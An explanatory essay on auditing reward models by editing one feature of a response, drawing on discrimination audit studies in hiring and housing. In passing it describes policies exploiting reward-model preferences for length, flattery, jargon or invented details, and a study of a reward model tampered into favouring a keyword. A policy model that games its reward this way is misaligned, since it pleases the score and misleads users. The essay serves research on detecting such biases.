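# Paired-perturbation audits of reward models and their hidden confounds

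## Reward models, audit studies and the comparison they share

A paired-perturbation audit tests a reward model, which gives responses to prompts a numerical score meant to represent human preference. The auditor changes one surface feature of a response, such as its length, formatting or flattery of the user, and has the model score both versions. If the versions differ in nothing else, the gap between the scores is the effect of that feature. Social scientists have used the same design for about half a century to detect discrimination by landlords and employers, sending out pairs of applicants who differ in race and, as far as possible, in nothing else. They have argued for decades about how closely such pairs can be matched. The same doubt applies to audits of reward models, because an edit that makes a response longer tends to change other things about it too, and those changes may affect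 the score.

### What a reward model does

Developers train a reward model on many thousands of comparisons. For each one, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. The reward model is a language model with a small added layer that makes it output a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, instead of a next word.

The rule that connects these numbers to the annotators' choices dates from 1952, when the statisticians Bradley and Terry worked out how to rank competitors from the results of their matches. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives for language models, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

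$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

As Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the formula assumes that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the one with the higher total, and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. They also point out that preference data are sparse. In the public chatbot arena, where people vote on anonymous answers from competing language models, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000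 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response is compared only once, with one other response. The reward model therefore has to predict scores from traits of the text, and its training doesn't show which traits people would endorse on reflection.

Surface features can influence reward scores through annotators' habits. Suppose hurried annotators consistently favour familiar formats or concise answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly. The scores then reverse the ranking annotators would give after careful thought for any pair in which the habit outweighs the difference in quality they attended to. A good fit to the preference data does not prevent this, because the data include the habit.

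Developers use the score in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model under training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy's weights towards responses that score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, to limit over-optimisation of the score. The second method, best-of-n, needs no training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour responses that the reward model scores highly, whether or not the scores are justified.

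Bradley-Terry training normally compares responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another would make no difference to the training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) accordingly treats reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a score of 4 on a cooking question and a score of 2 on a legal question that the cooking answer is better. A single score also doesn't translate into a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step to anyone who needs one.

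In practice, the prompt-level offsets carry some information about response quality, though Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of reference responses to the same prompt from each score. The subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt or any best-of-n choice, but the responses selected after it were less helpful for all six of the study's main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The offsets do not affect a paired audit, because both versions of a response answer the same prompt and the offset cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other.

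Some developers use a language model as a judge instead. *RRC* (2026) calls this type generative, in contrast to the discriminative type, which outputs only a score. The judge typically receives a written instruction, a prompt and two responses, then writes an assessment ending in a verdict. A widely copied instruction, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, asks for a short explanation followed by "A", "B" or a tie, and tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. Such a verdict compares two responses and can depend on which came first. Developers can also ask a judge to rate one response at a time, which makes it more like an ordinary reward model.

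### Paired testers and paired résumés

An audit study is a field test of discrimination in which matched people who differ in one trait apply for the same job or home. The largest are in housing. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has commissioned a national study roughly once a decade since 1977. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on the fourth, which ran more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. For each test, the researchers drew a recently advertised home at random and sent two trained testers to ask about it, one white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian. The testers were of the same sex and similar age, and presented themselves as clearly able to afford the home. Each separately recorded the homes the agent mentioned and showed. Agents told Black renters about 11.4% fewer available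 units than their white partners, and Black buyers about 17.0% fewer homes.

Agents do not treat any two visitors exactly alike, whatever their race. Turner and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a net measure, the share of tests that favoured the white tester minus the share that favoured the minority tester. The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance, but it may also hide some agents who do favour minorities.

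Similar audits in hiring revealed a problem with using live testers. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) tabulates results from Denver, where one pair of testers completed 53 audits. Employers offered the job to only the Black tester in 10 of them and to only the white tester in none. Another pair completed 18 audits, and employers chose only the white tester in 5 and only the Black tester in none. The two pairs may by chance have met very different employers, but it seems at least as likely that the testers differed in ways nobody had matched.

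A correspondence study replaces the testers with fictitious applications that differ in one signal, usually a name. The best known is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took real résumés from job websites, altered them enough to disguise their owners, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. They chose the names most distinctive of white or Black babies in Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not associate with the intended race. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with one of each pair randomly assigned a Black-sounding name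 and the other a white-sounding name.

The outcome was whether the employer called or e-mailed to offer an interview. Employers responded to 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as about eight extra years of work experience. A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more, raising their callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79%. The rate for applicants with Black-sounding names rose from 6.19% to 6.70%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

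Names were assigned at random, so the same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other. Differences in education or experience therefore cannot explain the gap. The gap reflects the effect of the name, which may signal more than race.

### Why comparing averages misleads

Economists gave up an easier method of measuring discrimination for reasons that apply almost unchanged to reward models. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) describes how earlier research used data on actual workers to regress earnings or employment on race and whatever the data recorded about each worker's productivity. Researchers then interpreted the remaining racial gap as discrimination. But an employer sees a great deal that no survey records, so two workers who look identical in the data may look quite different to the employer.

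Neumark's notation for a paired test shows what goes wrong. Let $\gamma$ be the true effect of discrimination, and let $U$ stand for everything relevant to the job that the researcher has not held equal. The average gap the researcher measures is then

$$\text{gap} = \gamma + \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{Black}}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{white}}]$$

and it equals $\gamma$ only if the uncontrolled traits have the same average in both groups. Adding more variables to a regression shrinks $U$ without ever showing that the remainder balances. Matched applicants are a different sort of remedy, because the researcher makes the two sides equal instead of hoping to find them so.

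The corresponding shortcut for a reward model is to take a set of existing responses, label which ones have the feature, and subtract one average score from the other. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive estimator:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if response $i$ has the feature and 0 if it does not, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ count the responses of each kind. For example, a reward model might give 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers in the dataset are correct but only 50% of the short ones are, the naive estimator returns 0.3, and an auditor who relies on it will wrongly report a bias towards length. More responses from the same source would make the estimate more precise but would not correct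 this error.

Reber and colleagues produced the error on purpose. They estimated how much one reward model favours a film review for starting with a vowel, an effect that should be zero. Then they added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. The more typos they added, the further the naive estimate moved from zero, because the model scored reviews lower for typos and the estimate counted the drop as an effect of the vowel. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model and removed reviews so that a growing share of the long ones were positive. The naive estimate of the effect of length shifted along with that share.

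Such correlations also occur naturally in ordinary data. The same researchers tested several leading reward models on standard datasets, using both the naive estimator and their own method, which compares rewritten versions of each response. The naive estimator gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Because the direction of the error depended on the feature, an auditor could not have corrected for it by rule of thumb.

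The auditor can see everything the reward model reads, whereas employers see things the economist does not. This advantage is limited, because nobody can list every trait of a text that might affect its score, let alone measure each one and put it in a regression. The paired design is therefore appealing. It compares a response with an edited version of itself, so any trait the edit leaves unchanged drops out, whether or not the auditor has listed it.

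### How far the likeness goes

| Discrimination study | Reward-model audit |
|---|---|
| Employer | Reward model |
| Job advertisement | Prompt |
| Résumé | Response |
| Name on the résumé | Target feature, the one property the auditor means to change |
| Callback | Score |
| Gap in callback rates | Average reward difference (score with the feature minus score without it) |

An employer cannot sensibly receive the same résumé twice under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences over thousands of applications. The résumés competed with one another and with those of real applicants. For any one résumé and advertisement, the researchers saw the outcome under only one name. A reward model scores each version of a response without reference to the other, so the auditor sees both outcomes. When a language-model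 judge reads the two versions side by side, its assessment of one can depend on the other.

Cost also limits field studies. The Associated Press, in *Housing Discrimination* (2013), put the cost of the national housing study at 9 million dollars, or roughly 1,100 dollars a test. Reber and colleagues spent about 60 dollars on having a language model rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. Reward model scores are also far more repeatable than estate agents' responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses on a different type of chip and at a different numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or better. An auditor can therefore run as many pairs as necessary and vary the edit at will. But more pairs cannot repair a bad edit. If every lengthened response also gains a clearer structure, an auditor with a hundred thousand pairs will measure the combined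 effect very precisely and still attribute all of it to length.

The outcomes also differ, because a callback is a yes or a no while a reward model gives every response a number. Bertrand and Mullainathan call callbacks a crude measure because they don't capture job offers or wages. In their data, 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone, and only 157 of 1,323 employers treated the two groups differently. Callbacks can't distinguish an employer with no preference from one whose preference was too mild to change a decision. A cut-off between yes and no can also produce a false gap when one group's unseen qualities vary more widely than the other's. With a reward model, a preference too weak to change any ranking still appears in the difference between two scores.

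## Deciding what the audit should measure

Before editing anything, an auditor has to decide what else may change along with the target feature and how the score should respond. The second decision is necessary because a reward model that reacts to length or flattery isn't necessarily making a mistake. Auditors who decide differently can test the same reward model for the same feature, report different findings, and both be right.

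### The feature alone, or with what it brings

When people write longer answers, they usually add content, such as an example or a caveat. These additions are mediators, which are traits that result from the feature being tested (here, length) and also affect the score. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score for a hundred extra words, regardless of content, and 0.5 for a worked example, and that a hundred extra words usually include one example. Adding a hundred words then raises the score by 0.7 if the auditor allows them to include an example, and by 0.2 if they are only padding.

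Write $y(w, m)$ for a response in which the feature is present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$) and the mediators take the value $m$. Let $M_1$ and $M_0$ be the values the mediators normally take with and without the feature. The two quantities are then

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1, M_1)) - r(x, y(0, M_0))\big]$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1, M_0)) - r(x, y(0, M_0))\big]$$

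An audit that targets the average treatment effect, meaning the effect of the feature alone, estimates the direct effect. For length, this shows a developer whether the reward model favours extra words regardless of what they add. The total effect also includes the changes that usually come with length, such as added examples, so it is closer to what happens when a policy lengthens its responses in the ordinary way. An added example is therefore a confound only if the audit is meant to estimate the direct effect.

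Auditors usually have a language model, the rewriter, make the edit, so its instructions must specify what the audit should measure. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of wording these instructions. They first created artificial personal statements by job applicants. They designed a causal diagram that fixed how traits such as gender, education and work experience influence one another, and a language model turned each combination of traits into text. With this diagram, they could change one trait, update every trait it affects, and have the text written again. This gave them a reference value for the total effect of the change on a classifier that rated the applicants.

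They then asked a second language model to make the same changes by rewriting the original statements. Their instructions distinguished mediators from what they call confounders, traits that influence both the target feature and the text. When the text answers a question, the writer's knowledge is a confounder, since someone who knows a subject may write longer and more accurate answers. An edit for length should not change accuracy, whichever effect the auditor wants to measure.

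| Instruction | What the rewriter had to hold fixed | Error | Order right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | Nothing specified | 0.59 | 49% |
| Fix All | Every other trait | 0.54 | 58% |
| Fix Confounders | The traits that influence the target | 0.55 | 55% |
| Mediators and Confounders | The confounders; the mediators named but left free | 0.57 | 54% |

The error is the distance between the estimated effects and the reference values, and the last column shows how often the estimates put two changes in the right order of size. Fix All does better than the fourth instruction on both measures, although Toker and colleagues call the fourth the best performer. The fourth instruction matches the definition of a total effect, while Fix All is closer to the direct effect. The gaps are small and come from one dataset and three classifiers, but they suggest that a rewriter does poorly when it has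 to guess how the mediators should change. An auditor who wants the total effect would do better to specify which additions the longer version should contain. The bare instruction to change one thing did worst, and its estimates ordered the changes no better than chance.

An auditor can also hold some mediators fixed and let others vary. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes the equivalent in research on fair algorithms, where the analyst traces the effects of race through other attributes and keeps only the effects that follow paths judged fair. In an audit for length, the auditor might hold the number of examples fixed, because a useful example deserves a higher score, and let repetition grow with the word count. Someone has to judge which additions deserve a higher score, because the causal diagram doesn't show this.

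### Features made of other features

A mediator can be separated from the feature that produces it, but some features consist of other features. Flattery may include praise for the question, agreement with the user's opinion and a warm tone, and it is hard to say what would remain of it with all three removed.

Social scientists have the same difficulty with race. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, list three obstacles to estimating its effect: nobody can assign race at random, almost everything else about a person comes after it, and the category is unstable. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, proposed splitting race into elements. A researcher can then expose people to a single racial cue, or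 study the effect of an element that varies within one racial group. The element must be relevant to the research question and possible to manipulate. Surnames qualify, since about 90% of Americans called Washington are Black and 98% of those called Yoder are white.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects that testing for the effect of race by changing a name treats race as a set of signs. She argues that social practices built the category over centuries, and that its signs affect how people read everything else about a person. An employer who sees a different name on a résumé may also read the same neighbourhood or degree differently. If she is right, no two applicants can differ only in race, so an experiment cannot isolate race by changing the name.

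Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reply that race can still be a cause if it is a summary of lower-level traits, much as "red" is a summary of crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, it doesn't matter which shade the experimenter uses. The summary works as long as the different ways of changing it have roughly the same effect, which may not be true of race. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé changes the applicant's likely race, and so does replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically Black university, but employers may respond differently to the two changes. Anyone who wants a single figure then has to weight the effects of such changes, and Mossé and colleagues accept that the weights depend partly on a view of what matters morally.

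They also describe an imaginary hiring audit in which a man and a woman with similar résumés give similar interview answers, both wearing makeup and skirts. One side says that only gender differs between the candidates. The other says that clothing norms are part of what gender is, so the test has compared a quite unusual candidate with an ordinary one.

Part of Kohler-Hausmann's objection does not apply to a reward model, because the two versions contain the same words outside the edit. If a compliment in the first line changes how the model scores the next paragraph, that change is part of the compliment's effect, which the auditor wants to measure. The question about makeup and skirts still applies. An auditor who adds praise but holds the tone fixed produces a cold compliment, and a critic can fairly ask whether that is still flattery.

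The auditor can edit praise, agreement and warmth separately and report the effect of each, without settling which of them count as flattery. Testing all eight combinations of the three also shows whether praise has a larger effect when agreement comes with it. If all three raise the score, the auditor can say that the model favours flattery. If praise raises the score but agreement with a false opinion lowers it, a single figure for flattery would hide this more useful result. Some of the eight versions will be texts that hardly anyone would write, so they are poor guides to how the model scores ordinary responses, though a policy under training may well produce odd text.

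Many audits change several components at once. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) told their rewriter to make responses more agreeable, which could include validating the user's view and copying the user's language. Their sycophancy figure therefore measures the combined effect of these changes, in whatever proportions the rewriter made them.

### When a preference counts as a bias

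Kohler-Hausmann thinks audit studies can reveal discrimination because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. Without that belief, a gap in callbacks would show only that employers treat the applicants differently. Auditors of reward models have no such widely shared belief to start from, since people disagree about whether longer or bulleted answers deserve higher scores.

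Economists distinguish two reasons for favouring one group of applicants. Under taste-based discrimination, an employer will pay to deal with one group instead of another even if both are equally qualified. Under statistical discrimination, the employer uses group membership as a proxy for qualifications. A reward model may use length as a proxy in the same way. If the longer answers in its training data tended to be more thorough, length is evidence of thoroughness, and a model that can't judge the content well will predict annotators' choices better by relying on it. One would then expect the extra reward for length to shrink on questions where quality is easy to judge from the text, and if it stayed the same, it would look more like a taste.

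Either kind can distort policy training, because a policy can add words without adding thoroughness. But the distinction matters when judging the reward model. A positive reward difference shows that the score depends on the feature. To call that dependence a bias, the auditor needs a standard for what the score should have been. Researchers have used human preferences on the same pairs, a stronger model's judgments, and correctness as standards.

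### Human preference on the same pairs

The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues is the fullest example of a human standard. They tested five features with 100 queries each: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from the public chatbot arena. For sycophancy, they generated queries that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 questions that people wrote about language-processing research and generated 22 more. GPT-4o wrote the responses and produced both versions of each by the double rewrite.

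Three people judged each pair, with "tie" as an option, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants in the United States and Britain, each of whom judged at most three pairs per feature. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so three of the researchers judged those, knowing what the study was about.

The researchers compared the votes with four reward models, all trained on the same public preference collection, and with three language models acting as judges. They used two measures. The first is the win rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the feature came out ahead. The second is the share of pairs on which model and people disagreed:

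$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the model favoured the version with the feature in pair $i$, $h_i$ is 1 if the human majority did, and both are otherwise 0. The two measures can come apart. If a model and a group of people each choose the flattering version in half the pairs, but in unrelated halves, their win rates are identical and they disagree half the time.

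| Feature | Win rate, reward models | Win rate, people | Change in disagreement after retraining, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

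The reward models chose the structured version nine times in ten, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about one pair in eight. The models were nearly indifferent to jargon, but people disliked it, and disagreement exceeded 50%, as it did for vagueness. Without the human choices for comparison, an auditor would identify structure as the worst problem and jargon as harmless. Across all five features, models went against the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

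The structure result is in some doubt because the paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery from a response where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers ran the instruction as printed, their structure pairs do not compare lists with prose.

The human votes are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement among annotators by scoring a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, leaving out ties and three-way splits. Three people choosing between two responses by coin toss would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes chose a tie. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, against 85.7% for vagueness. A reward model that had learned people's average preferences perfectly would therefore still disagree with many majority votes on length and sycophancy. The noise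 affects win rates less because it partly averages out across votes, but with 100 pairs each rate still has a margin of error of up to ten points.

To see where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with just 20.9% in the edited pairs. The annotators and questions were different, but the contrast fits statistical discrimination well. In ordinary data, jargon comes with other qualities that people like, so a model trained on that data can learn to reward jargon in place of those qualities.

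The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature in the edited pairs with the choices of reward models and people. The average correlation over the five features was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. Reward models therefore tended to choose responses with more of a feature, while people slightly tended to choose those with less.

Finally, they retrained the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the response that annotators had rejected, and trained the model to keep ranking the other response higher. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the win rates of models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together brought the win rate for length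 down to 45.2% and for jargon to just over 23%, close to the human figure.

Most of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness, the only features for which the interval in the table excludes zero. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Those increases could be due to chance, but Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection. That is plausible, because the reward models had not been choosing lists or flattery more often than people did, and the retraining pushed them below the human rate. A developer who treats every sensitivity as a fault risks the same overcorrection.

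Even with better annotators, an audit that uses human choices as its standard can accept preferences that people might not endorse. People chose the flattering version about half the time. If they had chosen it 80% of the time, a reward model that did the same would pass, even though many of them might say on reflection that they would rather not be flattered.

### A stronger judge, or correctness held constant

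Human judgements are expensive and slow to collect, so an auditor screening hundreds of features can't get them for each one. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead use a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge. They call a feature a bias if adding it raises the reward on average but the judge chooses the version with the feature in fewer than half the pairs. They then review the remaining candidates by hand and drop any that people would not find undesirable.

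The method found preferences that hardly anyone would defend. One leading reward model gave higher scores to some responses with triple spaces between the words. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the model's score by 2.52 on average, but the judge chose the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap in a single pair corresponds to a 93% preference for the higher-scoring response.

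This standard can't reveal any fault that the judge shares with the reward model. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and broadly shares human values, but the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Their three language-model judges, all capable systems at the time, chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people. An auditor who had used one of them as the standard would have concluded that a reward model with a strong preference for flattery was behaving correctly. A later judge may not have this fault, but the check by hand can't correct for it, because it only removes false alarms and doesn't cover biases that the judge missed.

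For the third standard, the auditor picks questions with checkable answers instead of asking for anyone's preference, and makes sure both versions of a response give the same answer. If the longer or more confident version then scores higher, the higher score can't be a reward for being right.

An auditor can make the test harder by setting the feature against the standard, for instance by pairing a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one. A reward model that chooses the polished answer is clearly wrong. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to human preference, using chatbot arena votes in which style pointed to one response and people chose the other. Five reward models agreed with the human choice in 20.3% to 50.7% of pairs, with an average of 32.8%. Because the test included only pairs with this conflict, the figures show how strongly style can outweigh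 other qualities when the two conflict, but not how often they do.

Two equally correct answers aren't necessarily equally good. One may be clearer, and a reader in a hurry has good reason to prefer the shorter one, so a small difference in reward may be justified. Flattery is also most likely on questions that have no correct answer, such as whether modern art is just lazy. The auditor can't hold correctness constant for these questions and has to go back to asking people or a judge.

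## Editing one feature and finding what else changed

After deciding what may change along with the target feature, the auditor has to make pairs in which as little else as possible changes. Every way of editing text introduces some off-target changes, which are differences between the two versions that the auditor did not intend. Editing methods differ in which off-target changes they introduce and how easy those changes are to spot.

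### Ways of making a pair

The simplest method is to insert one fixed phrase into every response, such as "Great question!" at the start. The auditor then knows exactly which words differ in each pair. But the phrase also adds length and delays the answer, and it suits some responses, such as an explanation of black holes, better than others, such as advice on a bereavement.

The score may also change because something was inserted, whatever the insertion contains. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, had eight language models rate invented applicants, some with a Chilean surname and some with no name. One of them, Qwen 3.7 Max, gave lower scores whenever a name appeared, by 2.74 points for surnames associated with the elite, 3.28 for common surnames and 5.81 for rare ones. An auditor who had compared only the applicants with elite surnames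 to those with no name would have reported a penalty for high status.

Rule-based edits use a program to swap pronouns, strip bullet points or double the spaces. A rule adds no new facts, and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it ignores context. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions by replacing "male" with "female" and switching the other gendered words. This can leave a patient with a medical history that no longer makes sense. Stripping bullet points can run separate items together into one ungrammatical sentence.

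A human editor can fit the compliment to the response and check that the facts stay the same. But human editing is slow and expensive, and editors may also tidy the prose. A common compromise is to have a language model make the edits and a person check them. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to translate prompts into African American Vernacular English, with a native speaker reviewing the results.

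A rewriter working alone is cheap enough to use for thousands of pairs, and its edits usually read well, but it also has the most freedom to change other things. Bharadwaj and colleagues told theirs to make each response longer but change "*nothing*" else. This is impossible because extra words add content, and the rewriter determined what that content was. They also told it to make responses vaguer by covering a wider range of topics without giving detail. The vague versions therefore had more breadth as well as less depth, and a reward model might favour them for their breadth.

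Instead of editing a response, an auditor can ask a language model for two new ones, one with the feature and one without. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) used a version of this method in *Alignment Tampering*. They had trained a policy whose better answers kept mentioning "AI", and then trained a reward model on comparisons between that policy's responses. To test whether the reward model now favoured the word itself, they had GPT-4.1-mini write both responses to each of 1,000 new prompts in a single output. It wrote a neutral response first, then one that was supposed to use "AI" frequently but match the first in everything else, including helpfulness, safety and length.

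The reward model scored the "AI" version higher in 76.9% of pairs, with an average score of 5.84 against 5.23. Four reward models from other developers did so in only 12.9% to 30.3% of pairs, and Hahm and colleagues conclude that these four have no bias towards the keyword. That conclusion is too strong, because an answer about house-training a puppy gets worse if it keeps bringing up AI, and the four models may have rewarded the word but penalised the irrelevance more. For the same reason, 76.9% may understate how strongly the first reward model favoured the word. GPT-4.1-mini also always wrote the "AI" version second, so any habitual difference between its first and second attempts would be counted as an effect of the keyword.

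Responses written independently can differ much more than matched pairs. In the matched pairs, one of the four outside models scored the "AI" version 4.5 points lower on average. Among the trained policy's own responses, the same model scored those containing "AI" about 31 points higher than those without it, because Hahm and colleagues had taught the policy to put the word in its good answers. Nobody would use those responses for an audit, but two separately generated answers can differ in quality in the same way on a smaller scale.

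### Why small leftovers matter

Neumark's equation for hiring tests, in which the measured gap includes any difference in the averages of uncontrolled traits, carries over to reward models if each off-target property adds a fixed amount to the score:

$$\text{mean reward difference} = \tau + \sum_k \beta_k\,\big(\bar{m}_{k,1} - \bar{m}_{k,0}\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the average treatment effect, $\bar{m}_{k,1}$ and $\bar{m}_{k,0}$ are the average amounts of property $k$ in the versions with and without the target feature, and $\beta_k$ is the change in score for each unit of that property. Suppose flattery alone adds 0.10 to the score and each citation adds 0.5, but the rewriter drops a citation from 30% of the responses it makes more flattering. Losing those citations lowers the average score by 0.15, so the model appears to penalise flattery by 0.05.

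Off-target changes that go up as often as down average out and only add noise. But a rewriter that follows the same instruction thousands of times tends to make the same kinds of change each time, which don't average out.

Close matching makes the problem worse in one respect. Neumark reports an argument by the economists Heckman and Siegelman (1993) that differences only weakly related to productivity can cause large biases because the researchers have equalised everything else. For example, a firmer handshake may decide who gets the job when two applicants have identical qualifications, though an employer would hardly notice it if their degrees and experience differed.

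How much an off-target change affects a reward model audit depends on how the auditor summarises the scores. A change that raises the reward by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the average reward difference however well the pairs match, but its effect on the win rate depends on how much else varies. Suppose the target feature has no effect and the remaining score differences follow a normal distribution around zero. If their standard deviation is 2, as it might be between unrelated responses, the extra 0.1 raises the win rate from 50% to 52%. If close matching has cut the standard deviation to 0.1, the same change raises the win rate to 84%.

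### What a name brings with it

The best-studied off-target changes in correspondence studies come from names, which can signal class as well as race. Fryer and Levitt (2004) found in Californian birth records that distinctively Black names were more common in poorer areas and among children of less educated parents. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, gives an example from New York. Black mothers account for 91.8% of the children named DaQuan and 92.1% of those named Jabari, but 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. An employer who rejects an applicant named DaQuan may be reacting to race, class or both.

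Employers may not draw this inference. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that the employers in their study did, and Crabtree et al. (2022) point out that people often misjudge economic facts, so birth records may not show what readers infer from a name.

Choosing names from better-educated families does not solve the problem, because these names also signal race less clearly. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names such as Jalen and Nia, but the 7,881 respondents to a survey by Gaddis were less likely to read these names as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Auditors of reward models face a similar trade-off. A compliment mild enough to leave the rest of the response unchanged may hardly count as flattery, so when auditors find no effect, the edit may only have been too weak.

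A further comparison can sometimes separate two signals. Elite Chilean surnames tend to be rare as well as prestigious, so X added a group of rare surnames with no particular status. When asked to guess people's backgrounds, all eight models associated the elite surnames with high status more than they did the other rare surnames, so rarity alone can't explain the association.

Names fail to meet a condition that political scientists call information equivalence. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied surveys that describe an imaginary situation and change one detail. Two descriptions are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything except that detail. Often they don't. For example, people who read that a country is "a democracy" also change their beliefs about where in the world it is.

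A reward model receives the whole response, so it has less to infer than a survey respondent does. But it usually can't check whether a claim is true. If confident answers in its training data tended to be accurate, confident wording may raise the score as though it were evidence of accuracy. Two versions can then make identical claims without being information equivalent, and comparing their facts won't reveal the difference.

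The same thing can happen inside the rewriter. Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon by asking theirs for specialist terms that would appeal to a technically proficient audience, and removed it by asking for language a non-expert could easily understand. Writers who address experts also leave out explanations and assume background knowledge, so an instruction about the audience is likely to change more than vocabulary.

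Specifying what should stay the same helps only partly. Dafoe and colleagues found that specifying background details in a survey evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. An auditor who tells the rewriter to keep the facts and length the same may still find that the tone has changed.

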